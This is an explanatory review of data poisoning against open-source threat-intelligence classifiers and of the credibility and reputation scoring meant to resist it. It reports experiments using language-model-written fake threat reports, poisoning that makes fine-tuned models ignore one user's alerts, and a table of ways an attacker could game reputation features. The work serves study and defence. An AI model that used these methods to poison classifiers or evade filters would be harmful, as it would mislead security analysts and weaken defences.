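# Defences against data poisoning in open-source intelligence classifiers: reputation weighting, source filtering and their limits

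## How classifiers learn from open sources and how they are poisoned

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from public material such as news, blogs, forums and social media. There is far more of it than people can read, so many systems first filter it with a text classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to pick out the items that matter. Data poisoning means planting or altering those examples so that the classifier learns errors an attacker wants. OSINT is unusually exposed to poisoning because anyone can publish the text that the classifier will later learn from.

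Researchers have studied the problem most directly in cyber threat intelligence, which deals with software flaws, attacks and attackers. Security teams read social media because news of a flaw often appears there first. Alves, Bettini and colleagues (2019), in *Processing Tweets for Cybersecurity Threat Awareness*, examined the 65 largest groups of reports that their system drew from Twitter (now X). About 43 per cent described serious flaws, and in half of those cases the tweets preceded the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, by eight days on average. This delay makes false reports hard to catch, because the database does not yet have an entry to check new reports against.

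### One post through the system

SYNAPSE, a system built by Alves and colleagues, follows the usual sequence. It collects every tweet from a list of accounts chosen by analysts, 80 of them in the evaluation, and discards any that mention none of the products the organisation uses. A tweet announcing a "Cisco Web Security Appliance HTTP POST Denial of Service Vulnerability", for example, passed this filter because it contained the word "cisco". SYNAPSE then removes links and common words and converts the rest of the tweet into 3,000 numbers, which reflect how often each word occurs in the tweet and how rare it is elsewhere. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, uses these numbers to decide whether the tweet is relevant, meaning that it mentions a threat to the monitored products. In tests it found about 90 per cent of the relevant tweets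 and wrongly marked under 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones as relevant.

SYNAPSE then grouped the Cisco tweet with its near-copies, picked the most typical one to show the analyst, and wrote a machine-readable alert for other security software to load. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, distilled a common design from a range of published systems. At this point in their design, an analyst verifies what the classifier has flagged. The system then scores the threat for severity and urgency, and the organisation acts. Alerts that the analyst confirms are added to the data for the next round of training. In such a system, the Cisco tweet would become a training example of a threat report, and the next version of the classifier would be slightly more likely to flag posts that resemble it.

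Operators cannot easily skip retraining. Alves and colleagues expected performance to fall as live posts drifted away from the training data, and suggested either training continuously on new examples or training a fresh model only on recent posts, such as those from the last three months. A short window removes old poison, but it also leaves less honest data to dilute new poison. SYNAPSE's training set held 3,705 labelled tweets from five months. Three months at that rate would give about 2,200, and 250 planted posts would then make up about a tenth of the total.

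The design used on Twitter in 2019 has remained in use. For *CTI Dataset Construction from Telegram* (2025), researchers collected 145,349 messages from 12 selected Telegram channels and used a classifier built on the language model BERT to pick out the threat reports. It is harder to say how many organisations run a full retraining loop on public text. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners and found that only five used machine learning, but they asked about producing intelligence from an organisation's own evidence rather than from public text.

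Some newer systems have a large language model look up documents in a store whenever it answers a question. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning in that setting, where a false report can do harm as soon as it enters the store. Deleting the report removes the cause, whereas a poisoned classifier keeps its error until someone retrains it on cleaner data.

### Who supplies the label

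Public posts don't come with labels, so somebody has to add them. For *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a doctoral student supported by two professors labelled 32,588 of the 430,187 collected tweets by hand. The researchers then used the trained model to label the rest. Anyone who trains a later model on such labels passes on the first model's mistakes, including any that an attacker introduced.

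In a working system, analysts can label training data through their ordinary clicks. SYNAPSE's designers proposed to start by presenting every filtered tweet as important, with a button for marking it "irrelevant". A tweet that nobody marks presumably counts as relevant, even if the analyst was just too tired to click. Emergency services have tried something similar. In *Interactive Learning for Identifying Relevant Tweets to Support Real-time Situational Awareness* (2019), users correct the labels on incoming tweets and the classifier retrains immediately.

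*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a retraining loop that uses records of web attacks rather than public text. Each day the system tests its classifier against everything the analysts have labelled, and it retrains if accuracy falls below 90 per cent. A mislabelled record lowers the measured accuracy of a classifier that gets it right, and then trains the replacement to repeat the labelling error.

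An attacker usually writes the text, but someone else labels it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" poisoning. It gives a parallel from malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Correctly labelled text can still damage a classifier. In an early attack on spam filters, from 2008, the attackers' spam contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. The messages were correctly labelled as spam, but the filter learned from them that ordinary words are a sign of spam, and it blocked more legitimate mail.

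### Poisoning, evasion and the errors an attacker may want

Evasion means crafting an input that fools a trained model, without altering its training data. In an OSINT pipeline, it is often the first step in poisoning. The classifier drops whatever it marks as irrelevant, so a planted threat report has to fool the current model before it can reach the analyst and, through the analyst, the next model's training data. Shafee and colleagues rate poisoning as the most demanding of the attacks they consider, because it takes persistence over many rounds and text varied enough to get past both people and software. They also poisoned a published tweet classifier, with serious effect.

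*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts the errors that poisoning causes into general degradation, targeted errors and backdoors. General degradation makes the classifier worse at everything, perhaps until analysts stop using it. NIST notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal the decline. A targeted error affects a few chosen items, such as posts about one product, and barely changes average accuracy. NIST describes this kind as notoriously hard to defend against.

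A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the output only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears. The attacker has to put the trigger in both the training posts and the later post, so a backdoor suits someone who wants their own false alarms to get through. It is of little use for suppressing a warning that a stranger will write, unless the trigger is a word the stranger would use anyway, such as the product's name. In that case, the backdoor is hard to distinguish from a targeted error.

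What the false items assert matters as well. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, describe three possibilities:

- **An invented threat.** The attacker announces a memory flaw in the Firefox browser that does not exist, and defenders waste their effort there.
- **A contradictory account of a real threat.** The database program MySQL has a flaw that lets outsiders slip commands into its queries; the attacker reports a memory flaw instead, and defenders guard against the wrong thing.
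- **A denial.** The attacker states that MySQL has no such flaw, or that the report of it was false.

These do not all harm a relevance classifier equally. In *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks*, Dionísio, Alves and colleagues (2019) trained their classifier on tweets labelled for relevance to the security of particular products, not for truth. The contradictory account of MySQL is relevant by that standard, so labelling it that way does the classifier little harm, though the false detail still reaches the alert. The denial is harder to label because an annotator could defend either choice, and it uses nearly the same words as the warning. If annotators mark denials as irrelevant, the classifier starts to associate the vocabulary of real warnings with irrelevant posts.

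### How much the attacker controls

Studies of poisoning usually state the attacker's power as a share, and the size of that share depends on whether it counts sources or posts. One account among 80 is 1.25 per cent of the accounts, but if it posts ten times as often as each of the others, it supplies 10/89 of the posts, or about 11 per cent. A defence that tolerates 5 per cent of bad posts could therefore fail against that one account. In the Telegram collection, a single channel is more than 8 per cent of the sources.

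An attacker can also use a source without owning it. Khurana and colleagues describe how attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that bombs at the White House had injured President Obama, which sent the Dow Jones index down 145 points in two minutes. The post deceived live readers and involved no retraining, but a classifier that trusted the account could have learned from it afterwards. Comment sections are easier to exploit. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), pages that accept submissions without a login make up a significant fraction of the crawlable web, so a planted comment may enter a training set under a respectable site's name.

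Alves and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls monitored accounts can also withhold news of the flaws they mean to exploit. They expected withheld or false reports to have little effect as long as the attacker held few accounts and analysts considered the accounts' reputations. That expectation depends on how hard it is to mount a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many accounts that appear to be independent.

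The threat also depends on how much the attacker knows about the classifier. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, built an early Twitter-based detector of exploited flaws and considered attackers with different levels of knowledge about it. Outsiders rarely see the training data, but Shafee and colleagues observe that public posts and vulnerability lists let them approximate it fairly well. The hardest attacker to stop is an adaptive one, who knows which defence is in place and designs the poison to pass it. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who is unaware of their credibility scores, so their results don't show whether the scores would work against an adaptive one.

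### A worked example

Suppose a classifier only counts words, and a product's name has appeared in 8 threat posts and 2 harmless ones. The classifier gives any new post containing the name a threat score of 8/10 = 0.8, and it flags everything above 0.5.

An attacker knows of a flaw in the product and wants the classifier to ignore future warnings about it. They publish thirty harmless posts that mention the product, such as tips, adverts and complaints about the price. The classifier flags them because the product's name scores 0.8, and the analyst correctly marks them as irrelevant. The next retraining lowers the score to 8/40 = 0.2, so the classifier now discards genuine warnings about the product.

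Suppose next that the defender distrusts the new accounts and counts each of their posts as a tenth of a post. The thirty planted posts now weigh 3, and the score recovers to 8/13 = 0.62. The attacker publishes a hundred instead. They weigh 10, the score is 8/20 = 0.4, and the warnings vanish again. In general, *n* planted posts of weight *w* give a score of

8 / (10 + *wn*),

which falls below 0.5 once *wn* exceeds 6. That takes seven posts at full weight and 61 at a tenth. The weighting has made the attack roughly ten times as laborious, which is little comfort if a program writes the posts.

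A cap on the attacker's total weight limits the damage however many posts they publish. If that cap is 3, the score never drops below 0.62. But the defender sees only accounts and has to guess who runs them. If the cap of 3 applies to each account instead, an attacker with three accounts can contribute 9, which lowers the score to 8/19 = 0.42.

Discounting new accounts also weakens genuine evidence when some of those accounts are honest. If four of the eight genuine threat posts came from new accounts, the same weighting reduces their count from 8 to 4.4. Against the original thirty planted posts, the score is 4.4/9.4 = 0.47, so the defence fails even if the attacker adds no more posts. Real classifiers combine many words, so a single count seldom decides the outcome, but planted examples bias them in the same direction.

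### Where a defence can act

Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families: removing suspect training items, limiting their influence during training, inspecting the finished model, repairing it, reconstructing a backdoor's trigger, and screening inputs when the model is in use. All of these work on the data or the model. In OSINT, defences can also use provenance, because many items carry a record of where they came from and their publishers may have a history. Jia and colleagues argue for using provenance because a brand-new threat is hard to verify from its text and a skilled attacker can imitate the style of a real report.

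A defender can start with the individual post and its author, computing a reputation score from evidence such as the account's age and past record. Source weighting and filtering act on whole accounts, websites or feeds, though Shafee and colleagues warn that lists of trusted sources go out of date and that trusted sources can be compromised. Sanitisation removes items whose text seems anomalous, whoever published them. Changes to the training method limit how far a small part of the data can change the result, for instance by training several models on separate portions and combining their predictions by vote. Some of these training methods come with a proof of how much poisoned data they can withstand.

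## Experiments that poison a threat-intelligence classifier

Shafee and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of poisoning a classifier that has no source-based defence. They attacked a neural network that Dionísio and colleagues had built to pick out security-related tweets. Its dataset holds 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 are security-related. Shafee's team made one fake for each of those 11,074, tested whether the classifier would accept them, and retrained it on those it accepted.

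These fakes looked like threat reports but described something harmless. The paper's example is a notice about an upgrade to the server software Apache MINA, laid out like the announcement of a flaw, with a "performance rating" in place of the severity score. The right label for such a text is "irrelevant", so every one that enters the training data as a threat is mislabelled. A report of an invented flaw in a real product would count as relevant under this classifier's labelling, and would probably do the classifier less harm.

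### Getting past the classifier

Three security professionals first removed 1,340 of the 11,074 fakes because they did not resemble security texts. The classifier marked 9,402 of the remaining 9,734 as security-related, a false positive rate of 97 per cent. This rate covers only fakes, so it does not measure how often the classifier wrongly marks ordinary tweets as security-related. Of the original fakes, 85 per cent got past both the reviewers and the classifier.

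The researchers had also revised the fakes until this particular classifier accepted more than 80 per cent of them. Few real attackers can see the output of the system they are attacking. But the tuning accounts for only a small part of the result, because the classifier had already accepted 87 per cent of an earlier batch. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, when used as classifiers, also accepted more of the revised fakes. Each had accepted 51 per cent of the earlier batch; GPT-4o accepted 75 per cent of the revised one and GPT-5-mini 68 per cent. However, the same two models had written the fakes, so this is weak evidence that tuning fakes against one classifier makes them work better against an unrelated one.

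Newer and longer text made little difference. Shafee and colleagues repeated the test with fakes based on passages from threat reports written between 2020 and 2024. The specialised classifier accepted 97 per cent of these, GPT-4o 81 per cent and GPT-5-mini 74 per cent. For passages of 256 to 1,000 characters, the rates were 96, 76 and 69 per cent.

In a further test the researchers mixed the 11,074 genuine threat tweets with 5,000 ordinary tweets and 5,000 fakes. The specialised classifier scored a genuine threat higher than a randomly chosen ordinary tweet or fake 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If it still ranked nearly all the ordinary tweets below the genuine threats, those comparisons alone would account for about 50 percentage points, so it must have scored the fakes above the genuine threats more than nine times in ten. The alternative is that it also did badly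 on the ordinary tweets, which would be hard to reconcile with its usual performance.

Shafee and colleagues had a language model reword each genuine threat tweet ten times. The classifier labelled 88 per cent of the 110,740 results as security-related, compared with 97 per cent of the screened fakes. They conclude that it relies on vocabulary and layout rather than meaning.

### Retraining on the fakes

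For the poisoning test, Shafee and colleagues took the 9,402 fakes that had passed both reviewers and classifier, labelled them as security-related, and added them to the training data over seven rounds. They retrained the classifier after each round and measured three things. Recall is the share of genuine threat tweets that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of the tweets it flags that really are security-related. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

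F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either of its parts is low, so a classifier cannot earn a good score by flagging everything.

The shares in the table below assume that the researchers trained on the whole dataset. With 4,500 fakes, for example, the enlarged set has 35,781 items, so the fakes make up about 13 per cent of it.

| Fakes added so far | Share of all training items | Share of items labelled as threats | Recall | Precision | F1 |
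|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 4% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.935 |
| 1,500 | 5% | 12% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.920 |
| 4,500 | 13% | 29% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.905 |
| 6,000 | 16% | 35% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.860 |
| 7,242 | 19% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.783 |
| 8,734 | 22% | 44% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.696 |
| 9,402 | 23% | 46% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.573 |

Between the first round and the third, 4,000 extra fakes lowered F1 by only 0.03, but the next 4,902 lowered it by another 0.33. By then, nearly half of the training examples labelled as threats were fake. An operator who tracked F1 would have seen little to worry about until fakes made up more than a tenth of the data, even with correctly labelled test examples. If the operator drew the test examples from the same analyst-confirmed posts, some would carry the same wrong labels, and a poisoned classifier would be scored as correct for matching them.

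After thousands of texts mislabelled as threats were added, the number of genuine threats the classifier missed rose from 734 to 5,537, while false alarms rose from 638 to 2,373. The large rise in missed threats is odd, because extra threat labels ought to make a classifier readier to call things threats. Shafee and colleagues attribute this to the mislabelled texts blurring the boundary between the two classes. That may be right, but they report no comparison run that would test it, such as adding the same number of genuine threat tweets. Such a run would also have controlled for the change in class balance, since the poisoning raised the share of items labelled as threats from 35 per cent to 50 per cent. That shift would normally reduce missed threats, so it is unlikely to have caused the increase, though it could account for some of the false alarms.

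The figures also have problems. For round five, the paper lists 750 missed threats and 1,000 false alarms, fewer than in round four, yet recall and precision both fall. A recall of 0.77 on 11,074 threat tweets would mean about 2,550 missed, so the counts for that round are probably wrong. In round four, precision and recall of 0.85 would give an F1 of about 0.85, not 0.860. The drop in the last round, from 0.696 to 0.573 after only 668 more fakes, is suspiciously steep. Shafee and colleagues repeated the acceptance test three times but report no repeats for the retraining test, so some of that drop may be chance.

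The error counts also suggest that the researchers scored every version of the classifier on all 11,074 genuine threat tweets. If those tweets were also in the training set, the classifier was tested on examples it had been trained on, and it would probably do worse on new posts. If the researchers held some tweets back from training, fakes made up a larger share of the training set than the table shows. For example, if they trained on half the dataset, 4,500 fakes would be 22 per cent of the training set.

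The main finding still holds that a large enough volume of mislabelled text ruins this classifier, but these caveats make the estimate of exactly when the damage begins unreliable.

### What the attack would take

Several thousand accepted posts is a lot for one attacker, but a smaller training set would presumably require fewer, and many systems learn from far fewer than 31,281 tweets. To reach the same proportions in SYNAPSE's 3,705 tweets, an attacker would need about 530 fakes instead of 4,500, or about 1,110 instead of 9,402. If the operator retrained only on the last three months, or roughly 2,200 tweets, the attacker would need about 320 or 660.

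Fake texts take little effort to write. Shafee and colleagues used ordinary commercial language models, and 9,402 of the 11,074 fakes they generated, about 85%, were accepted.

The researchers put the fakes straight into the training data, with no accounts attached, so their test skipped the step likely to take an attacker the most effort, which is getting the fakes collected. Against a system that follows 80 chosen accounts, an attacker would first have to take over some of those accounts or persuade the analysts to add new ones. Honest posts would also keep arriving between rounds and dilute the poison, whereas in the experiment only fakes arrived. The results best match a system that collects by keyword from anyone who posts.

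Confirmed cases are scarce, and Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose poisoning of their threat-intelligence platforms. The recorded cases are mostly false news, such as invented data breaches that criminals advertise on forums and that the press or automated feeds then repeat.

### Targeted attacks and newer models

All of the damage in this experiment was general, but an attacker with a particular operation to hide would prefer a targeted error. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) tests this kind of attack on language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further on a small set of examples, to sort security alerts. Poisoned examples led a model to dismiss genuine alerts from one specific user, while the model otherwise seemed to have improved. A good overall F1 score is therefore weak evidence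 that a classifier has not been poisoned. The training data were alerts rather than public posts, so the study does not show how an outsider would get poisoned examples into the training data.

Nobody appears to have repeated the retraining test on a newer threat-intelligence classifier. Recent work examines how language models respond to manipulated reports without retraining. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) asked models to list the attack techniques described in a threat report, using the standard catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. They then inserted plausible claims that the evidence did not support. GPT-5.5's precision, the share of its listed techniques that belonged in the correct answer, fell from 0.335 to 0.266.

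Jin and Shin's own system, in which several models debate each disputed technique, fell from 0.722 to 0.662. This loss of 0.060 is close to GPT-5.5's loss of 0.069. Jin and Shin present their system as much more robust because it lost 8 per cent of its score and GPT-5.5 lost 21 per cent, but most of that difference comes from their system's higher starting score. When they instead mixed in passages from unrelated reports, their system lost slightly more than GPT-5.5, 0.065 against 0.057, though it remained the more accurate of the two throughout.

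This sort of failure can happen without an attacker. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on a wide range of threat-intelligence tasks, and identified contradictions between sources as one of three main causes of error. A planted report adds another contradiction of the kind that the models already handle badly.

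### A corrupted knowledge graph

The idea of poisoning threat intelligence with machine-written text goes back to the language model GPT-2. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to write false threat reports. They fed one, about the SolarWinds hack, to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. In that hack, attackers got into many organisations through a supplier's network software.

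The system mistook two meaningless phrases in the report, "clicks an icon" and "connect the service", for attack techniques and recorded that the SolarWinds attackers had used them. A query for the techniques behind the hack then returned four answers, two of them false. Anyone who wrote detection rules from that list would have been looking partly for the wrong things.

This demonstration used a single example, so it doesn't show how often such a system would accept a fake. One false report was enough to corrupt the graph because the graph stores individual claims, whereas the classifier's performance collapsed only after thousands of fakes. The graph is also easier to repair if its operator has recorded which report each claim came from.

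### Can analysts spot the fakes?

Shafee and colleagues did not really test whether an analyst who confirms alerts before retraining would stop the poison. Their three reviewers knew that every text was fake and judged only whether it resembled a security text. They passed 88 per cent of the texts. The researchers then treated each pass as if an analyst had confirmed a real alert, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An analyst who reads the Apache MINA notice to identify the threat would presumably notice that there isn't one. The retraining results therefore apply to a system whose reviewers look only at style, or to one with no reviewers.

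Ranade and colleagues asked ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to label 56 texts each as true or fake. Half the texts were real and half were generated by GPT-2. The professionals accepted the fakes as true in 220 of 280 judgements, the 78.5 per cent that later work quotes. That figure is misleading on its own, because they accepted the real texts less often, in 206 of 280 judgements. They labelled about three quarters of all the texts true, and were right 47.5 per cent of the time. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, which its own table contradicts. The fakes they caught tended to have more language errors, a clue that has become less useful as language models have improved.

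Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) later got much the same result in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*. They showed 100 short texts to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. Half of the texts came from a small language model, and the researchers had chosen its most realistic ones. The participants averaged 49.95 per cent correct, and the best, a student, reached 61 per cent. On average, they judged 57 per cent of both the generated and the human-written texts to be human. Background made no difference in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) either, where annotators with and without computing experience failed to tell generated threat intelligence from real threat intelligence.

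Machine-written text is also hard to recognise outside security. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57 per cent of machine-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

Some language models do better than people at telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. On the same 100 texts, Pietrzak and colleagues measured 52 per cent for GPT-4o, 66 per cent for Llama 4, 85 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 87 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an OSINT analyst needs to know whether a text is true, and knowing who wrote it doesn't settle that, because an honest researcher may use a language model to write up a real flaw and an attacker can type a false report by hand.

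Training might help analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 intelligence analysts, in which those who had taken a course were better at telling real images from generated ones. Generated images often contain visible flaws that a course can point out, but it is unclear what a course could point out in a well-written generated paragraph.

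Ranade and colleagues barred their participants from using search engines, which is probably the most important factor in their result. One of their fakes described the Chinese hacking group APT41 as Russian, an error that a quick search could have exposed. Analysts can look things up at work, so these experiments likely understate what a careful reviewer would catch.

However, spending a minute on each item is practical only if there are few items. The classifier let through 97,865 of the reworded threat tweets that Shafee and colleagues produced. At a minute each, they would take one analyst about 200 working days. Grouping near-copies, as SYNAPSE does, would reduce that time considerably, but an attacker who varies the subject as well as the wording would evade some of the grouping.

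Correctly rejecting a post may not be enough, because a system that also learns from rejected posts can still come to ignore real warnings. Looking up a reported flaw helps little when the flaw is brand new, because the analyst may have only the account that reported it and that account's past posts to judge by.

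## Experiments that score posts and authors for credibility

Intelligence services were grading their informants long before they had classifiers. Many still use the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War. An officer gives each report one grade for its source and another for its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, sets out the wording that the US Army and NATO used:

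| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The officer is meant to choose the two grades independently. A5 is an improbable story from an excellent source, and E1 is a confirmed report from a source with a bad record.

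According to *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), F means only that the source has no reporting history, not that it ranks lowest. An honest researcher who opens an account to announce a new flaw starts at F6, and so does an attacker's new account, so the code cannot distinguish them. Grade 1 also has a weakness. Samet asked what happens when a few sources confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable item, which someone who runs several accounts can arrange.

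Officers tend to give a report's source and content matching grades. Samet describes an army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that matched pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87 per cent of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Some agreement is expected, because reliable sources are right more often, but a grade shared by three reports in four does little to sort good reports from bad ones. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about 15 per cent of the time when grading sources and 49 per cent of the time when grading content. A step-by-step decision chart did not help them.

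Samet then tested 37 army captains. About three-quarters of them treated the two scales as highly correlated. Each captain was fairly consistent in judging how likely a report with a given grade was to be true, but the captains differed widely from one another. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single number, the likelihood that the report is true, which would already account for the source's record.

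The wording of the question also affects the answer. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed combinations of grades to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. The analysts rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy a piece of information was, but E1 above A5 when asked how likely it was to be accurate. "Credibility" labels collected to train a model are likely to have a similar problem, since some labellers may judge the author and others the claim.

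### A reputation score for Reddit posts

Khurana and colleagues built the best-known scoring system aimed specifically at poisoned threat intelligence. It gives each post a single score, much as Samet had proposed. They described the system in 2018 and published it in 2019 with Aritran Piplai as an additional author.

The researchers collected 14,500 posts from Reddit forums on security and related subjects, and picked 2,000 at random for labelling. Five graduate students who specialised in cybersecurity labelled these posts as credible or non-credible, with three students judging each post. The students could consult entries in a public list of software flaws and links to established news and security sites. The researchers kept only the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were labelled credible and 253 non-credible.

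The 794 discarded posts were presumably the harder ones, so the system's results are probably better than they would be on all incoming posts. The 253 non-credible posts were ones the students didn't believe, and nothing suggests that anyone had planted them to poison a classifier.

The system combines two models. The first finds the security terms in a post's text and looks up an embedding for each, a list of numbers learned so that terms used in similar contexts have similar numbers. It adds the embeddings together to get one vector for the post. The vectors for credible posts form one cluster, and those for non-credible posts form another.

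The second model is a support vector machine that looks at the post's circumstances and its author:

- **The post:** its length and age, its votes, comments and cross-posts, and the rating that a service called Web of Trust gives to any site it links to.
- **The author:** the account's age, the length of its name, whether its owner has a verified email address or moderates a forum, and its karma, Reddit's running tally of the approval that a user's links and comments have earned.

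Each model produces a number between 0 and 1. With P_e for the text and P_s for the author and post features, the combined prediction is

P_f = (0.58 × P_e + 0.47 × P_s) / (0.58 + 0.47),

and the system accepts the post as credible if P_f exceeds 0.6. The researchers found the two weights by experiment.

With these weights, the author's record has little power to block a post. If the text scores a perfect 1, the post passes as long as P_s, the score for author and post features, is above 0.11, so an attacker who can write convincing text hardly needs a good account. If P_s is 1, the text still needs a score of about 0.28.

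For analysts, the researchers also wanted a score that was easy to read:

s_c = 1 − d_c / (d_c + d_i),

where d_c is the distance from the post's vector to the centre of the credible cluster and d_i is the distance to the centre of the non-credible one. A post at the credible centre scores 1, a post halfway between the two scores 0.5, and a post at the non-credible centre scores 0. One post announced that an exploit for an add-on to the website software Joomla "just works". Its distances were 0.00697 and 0.02646, which gives 1 − 0.00697/0.03343 = 0.79. A joking post about a botched repair to the cryptocurrency Verge scored 0.10. Neither score establishes whether the post was true, and an attacker could easily have written the first one.

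As written, the formula uses only these distances, so the author's history has no effect on the score the analyst sees. The text model also ignores every word that is not a security term, including "no" and "not". "MySQL has a SQL injection flaw" and "MySQL has no SQL injection flaw" therefore get the same vector and score. Khurana and colleagues listed such denials among the attacks they wanted to stop.

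### How well it worked

The researchers tested the system on about equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, so guessing would be right about half the time. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of non-credible posts that the system accepted as credible.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of credible posts accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and post features alone | 58.0% | 55% | 40% |
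| Text alone | 66.9% | 62% | 31% |
| Both together | 71.5% | 69% | 26% |

The author and post features, which are closest to what people usually mean by reputation, did little better than guessing. They classified about 294 of 506 test posts correctly, compared with about 253 expected by chance. Adding them to the text model produced roughly 23 more correct answers. That is a real contribution if it holds up, but 506 posts are too few to measure it precisely.

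The headings in the paper's table of errors are misplaced. The paper's other figures imply that the combined system accepted 174 credible posts and rejected 77, and accepted 67 non-credible posts and rejected 188.

On Reddit itself about 21 per cent of the labelled posts were non-credible, so the balanced test gives a poor picture of ordinary use. With the same error rates and 1,000 posts in Reddit's proportions, the filter would do this:

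| | Arriving | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 790 | 548 | 242 |
| Non-credible | 210 | 55 | 155 |

The share of bad posts falls from 21 per cent to about 9 per cent (55 of the 603 remaining posts), but the operator loses 242 of the 790 good posts, or 31 per cent.

These counts include 255 non-credible posts, but the students had labelled only 253 as non-credible. The totals would match if the researchers had counted non-credible posts as the positives. In that case, about 582 credible and 64 non-credible posts would pass. Non-credible posts would then make up 10 per cent of those that passed, and 26 per cent of credible posts would be lost, so the results would change little.

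Cutting the share of dubious posts from 21 to 9 per cent could matter a great deal. In the retraining experiment by Shafee and colleagues, fakes badly damaged the classifier when they made up about a fifth of the training data, but did little harm below a tenth. The comparison assumes the filter would reject those fakes as often as it rejects dubious Reddit posts. However, the fakes closely imitate real threat reports, so a text model that counts security terms would probably let most of them through.

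When poison is rare, the filter removes more good posts for each bad one. If only 20 posts in 1,000 are bad, the same filter removes about 15 of them and 301 good ones, or about twenty good posts for each bad one, compared with fewer than two at Reddit's proportions. An operator who faces only occasional poisoning might reasonably decide that the filter does more harm than the poisoning would.

Khurana and colleagues didn't train a threat classifier on the filtered posts, so they don't show whether filtering protects one. The 242 lost posts might just repeat information found in other posts, or they might include the only early warnings about some products. A classifier trained without those warnings could be worse at recognising new threats, even though its training data was cleaner.

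### What an attacker could acquire

Nor did they test an adaptive attacker, who would start with the features that the system rewards. The researchers identified the strongest signs of credibility, and someone with time can obtain all of them:

| Sign of credibility | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|
| A link to a highly rated site | Link to any real article on that site |
| A longer post | Ask a language model for more detail |
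| Link and comment karma | Share popular links and comments for a while, or buy an account that already has karma |
| An older post | Publish early and wait |

The link is the easiest feature to exploit, because the system uses the linked site's rating without checking whether the page supports the post. A false report about Firefox could link to a genuine BBC article about something else. The labelling may also have made this feature look more useful than it is. The students who labelled the posts could consult links to reputable sites, so the model may have partly learned how they checked posts rather than which posts were true.

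Weaker features are no better protected. An attacker can use other accounts to supply votes and comments, verifying an email address takes minutes, and anyone who starts a Reddit forum becomes its moderator. Karma at least takes time or money to acquire, so it is a more useful obstacle than the link or the length, but it also hinders honest newcomers, who may have more reason than the attacker to give up.

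A system that favours older posts and waits a week for each one to age loses most of the eight-day lead that Alves and colleagues measured over the official database. If it doesn't wait, every incoming post is new, so age can't distinguish one from another. Votes and comments have the same problem, since a five-minute-old post has hardly any.

The 71.5 per cent accuracy therefore applies to posts that had been online long enough to gather a history, and would probably be lower on live posts. Hindsight may also explain part of the link between age and credibility, because a database entry or news story might have confirmed an older post by the time the students judged it.

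### Believability and provenance

Khurana and colleagues drew on *TweetCred* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2014), an earlier system with far more users. It was a browser add-on that scored tweets as people read them. Over three months, 1,127 people installed it, and it scored about 5.4 million tweets. The scale ran from 1 (low) to 7 (high), according to the survey *SOK* (2021).

TweetCred showed more than a decade ago that automatic scoring was fast enough for live use. But Gupta and colleagues defined credibility as whether a person would find the tweet believable or trustworthy. Predicting this is reasonable during an earthquake, when much of the bad material is spam and careless rumour. It is close to the wrong target for defending against poisoning, because a competent attacker writes fakes that people will believe, and a system that predicts belief more accurately should give a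 good fake a higher score.

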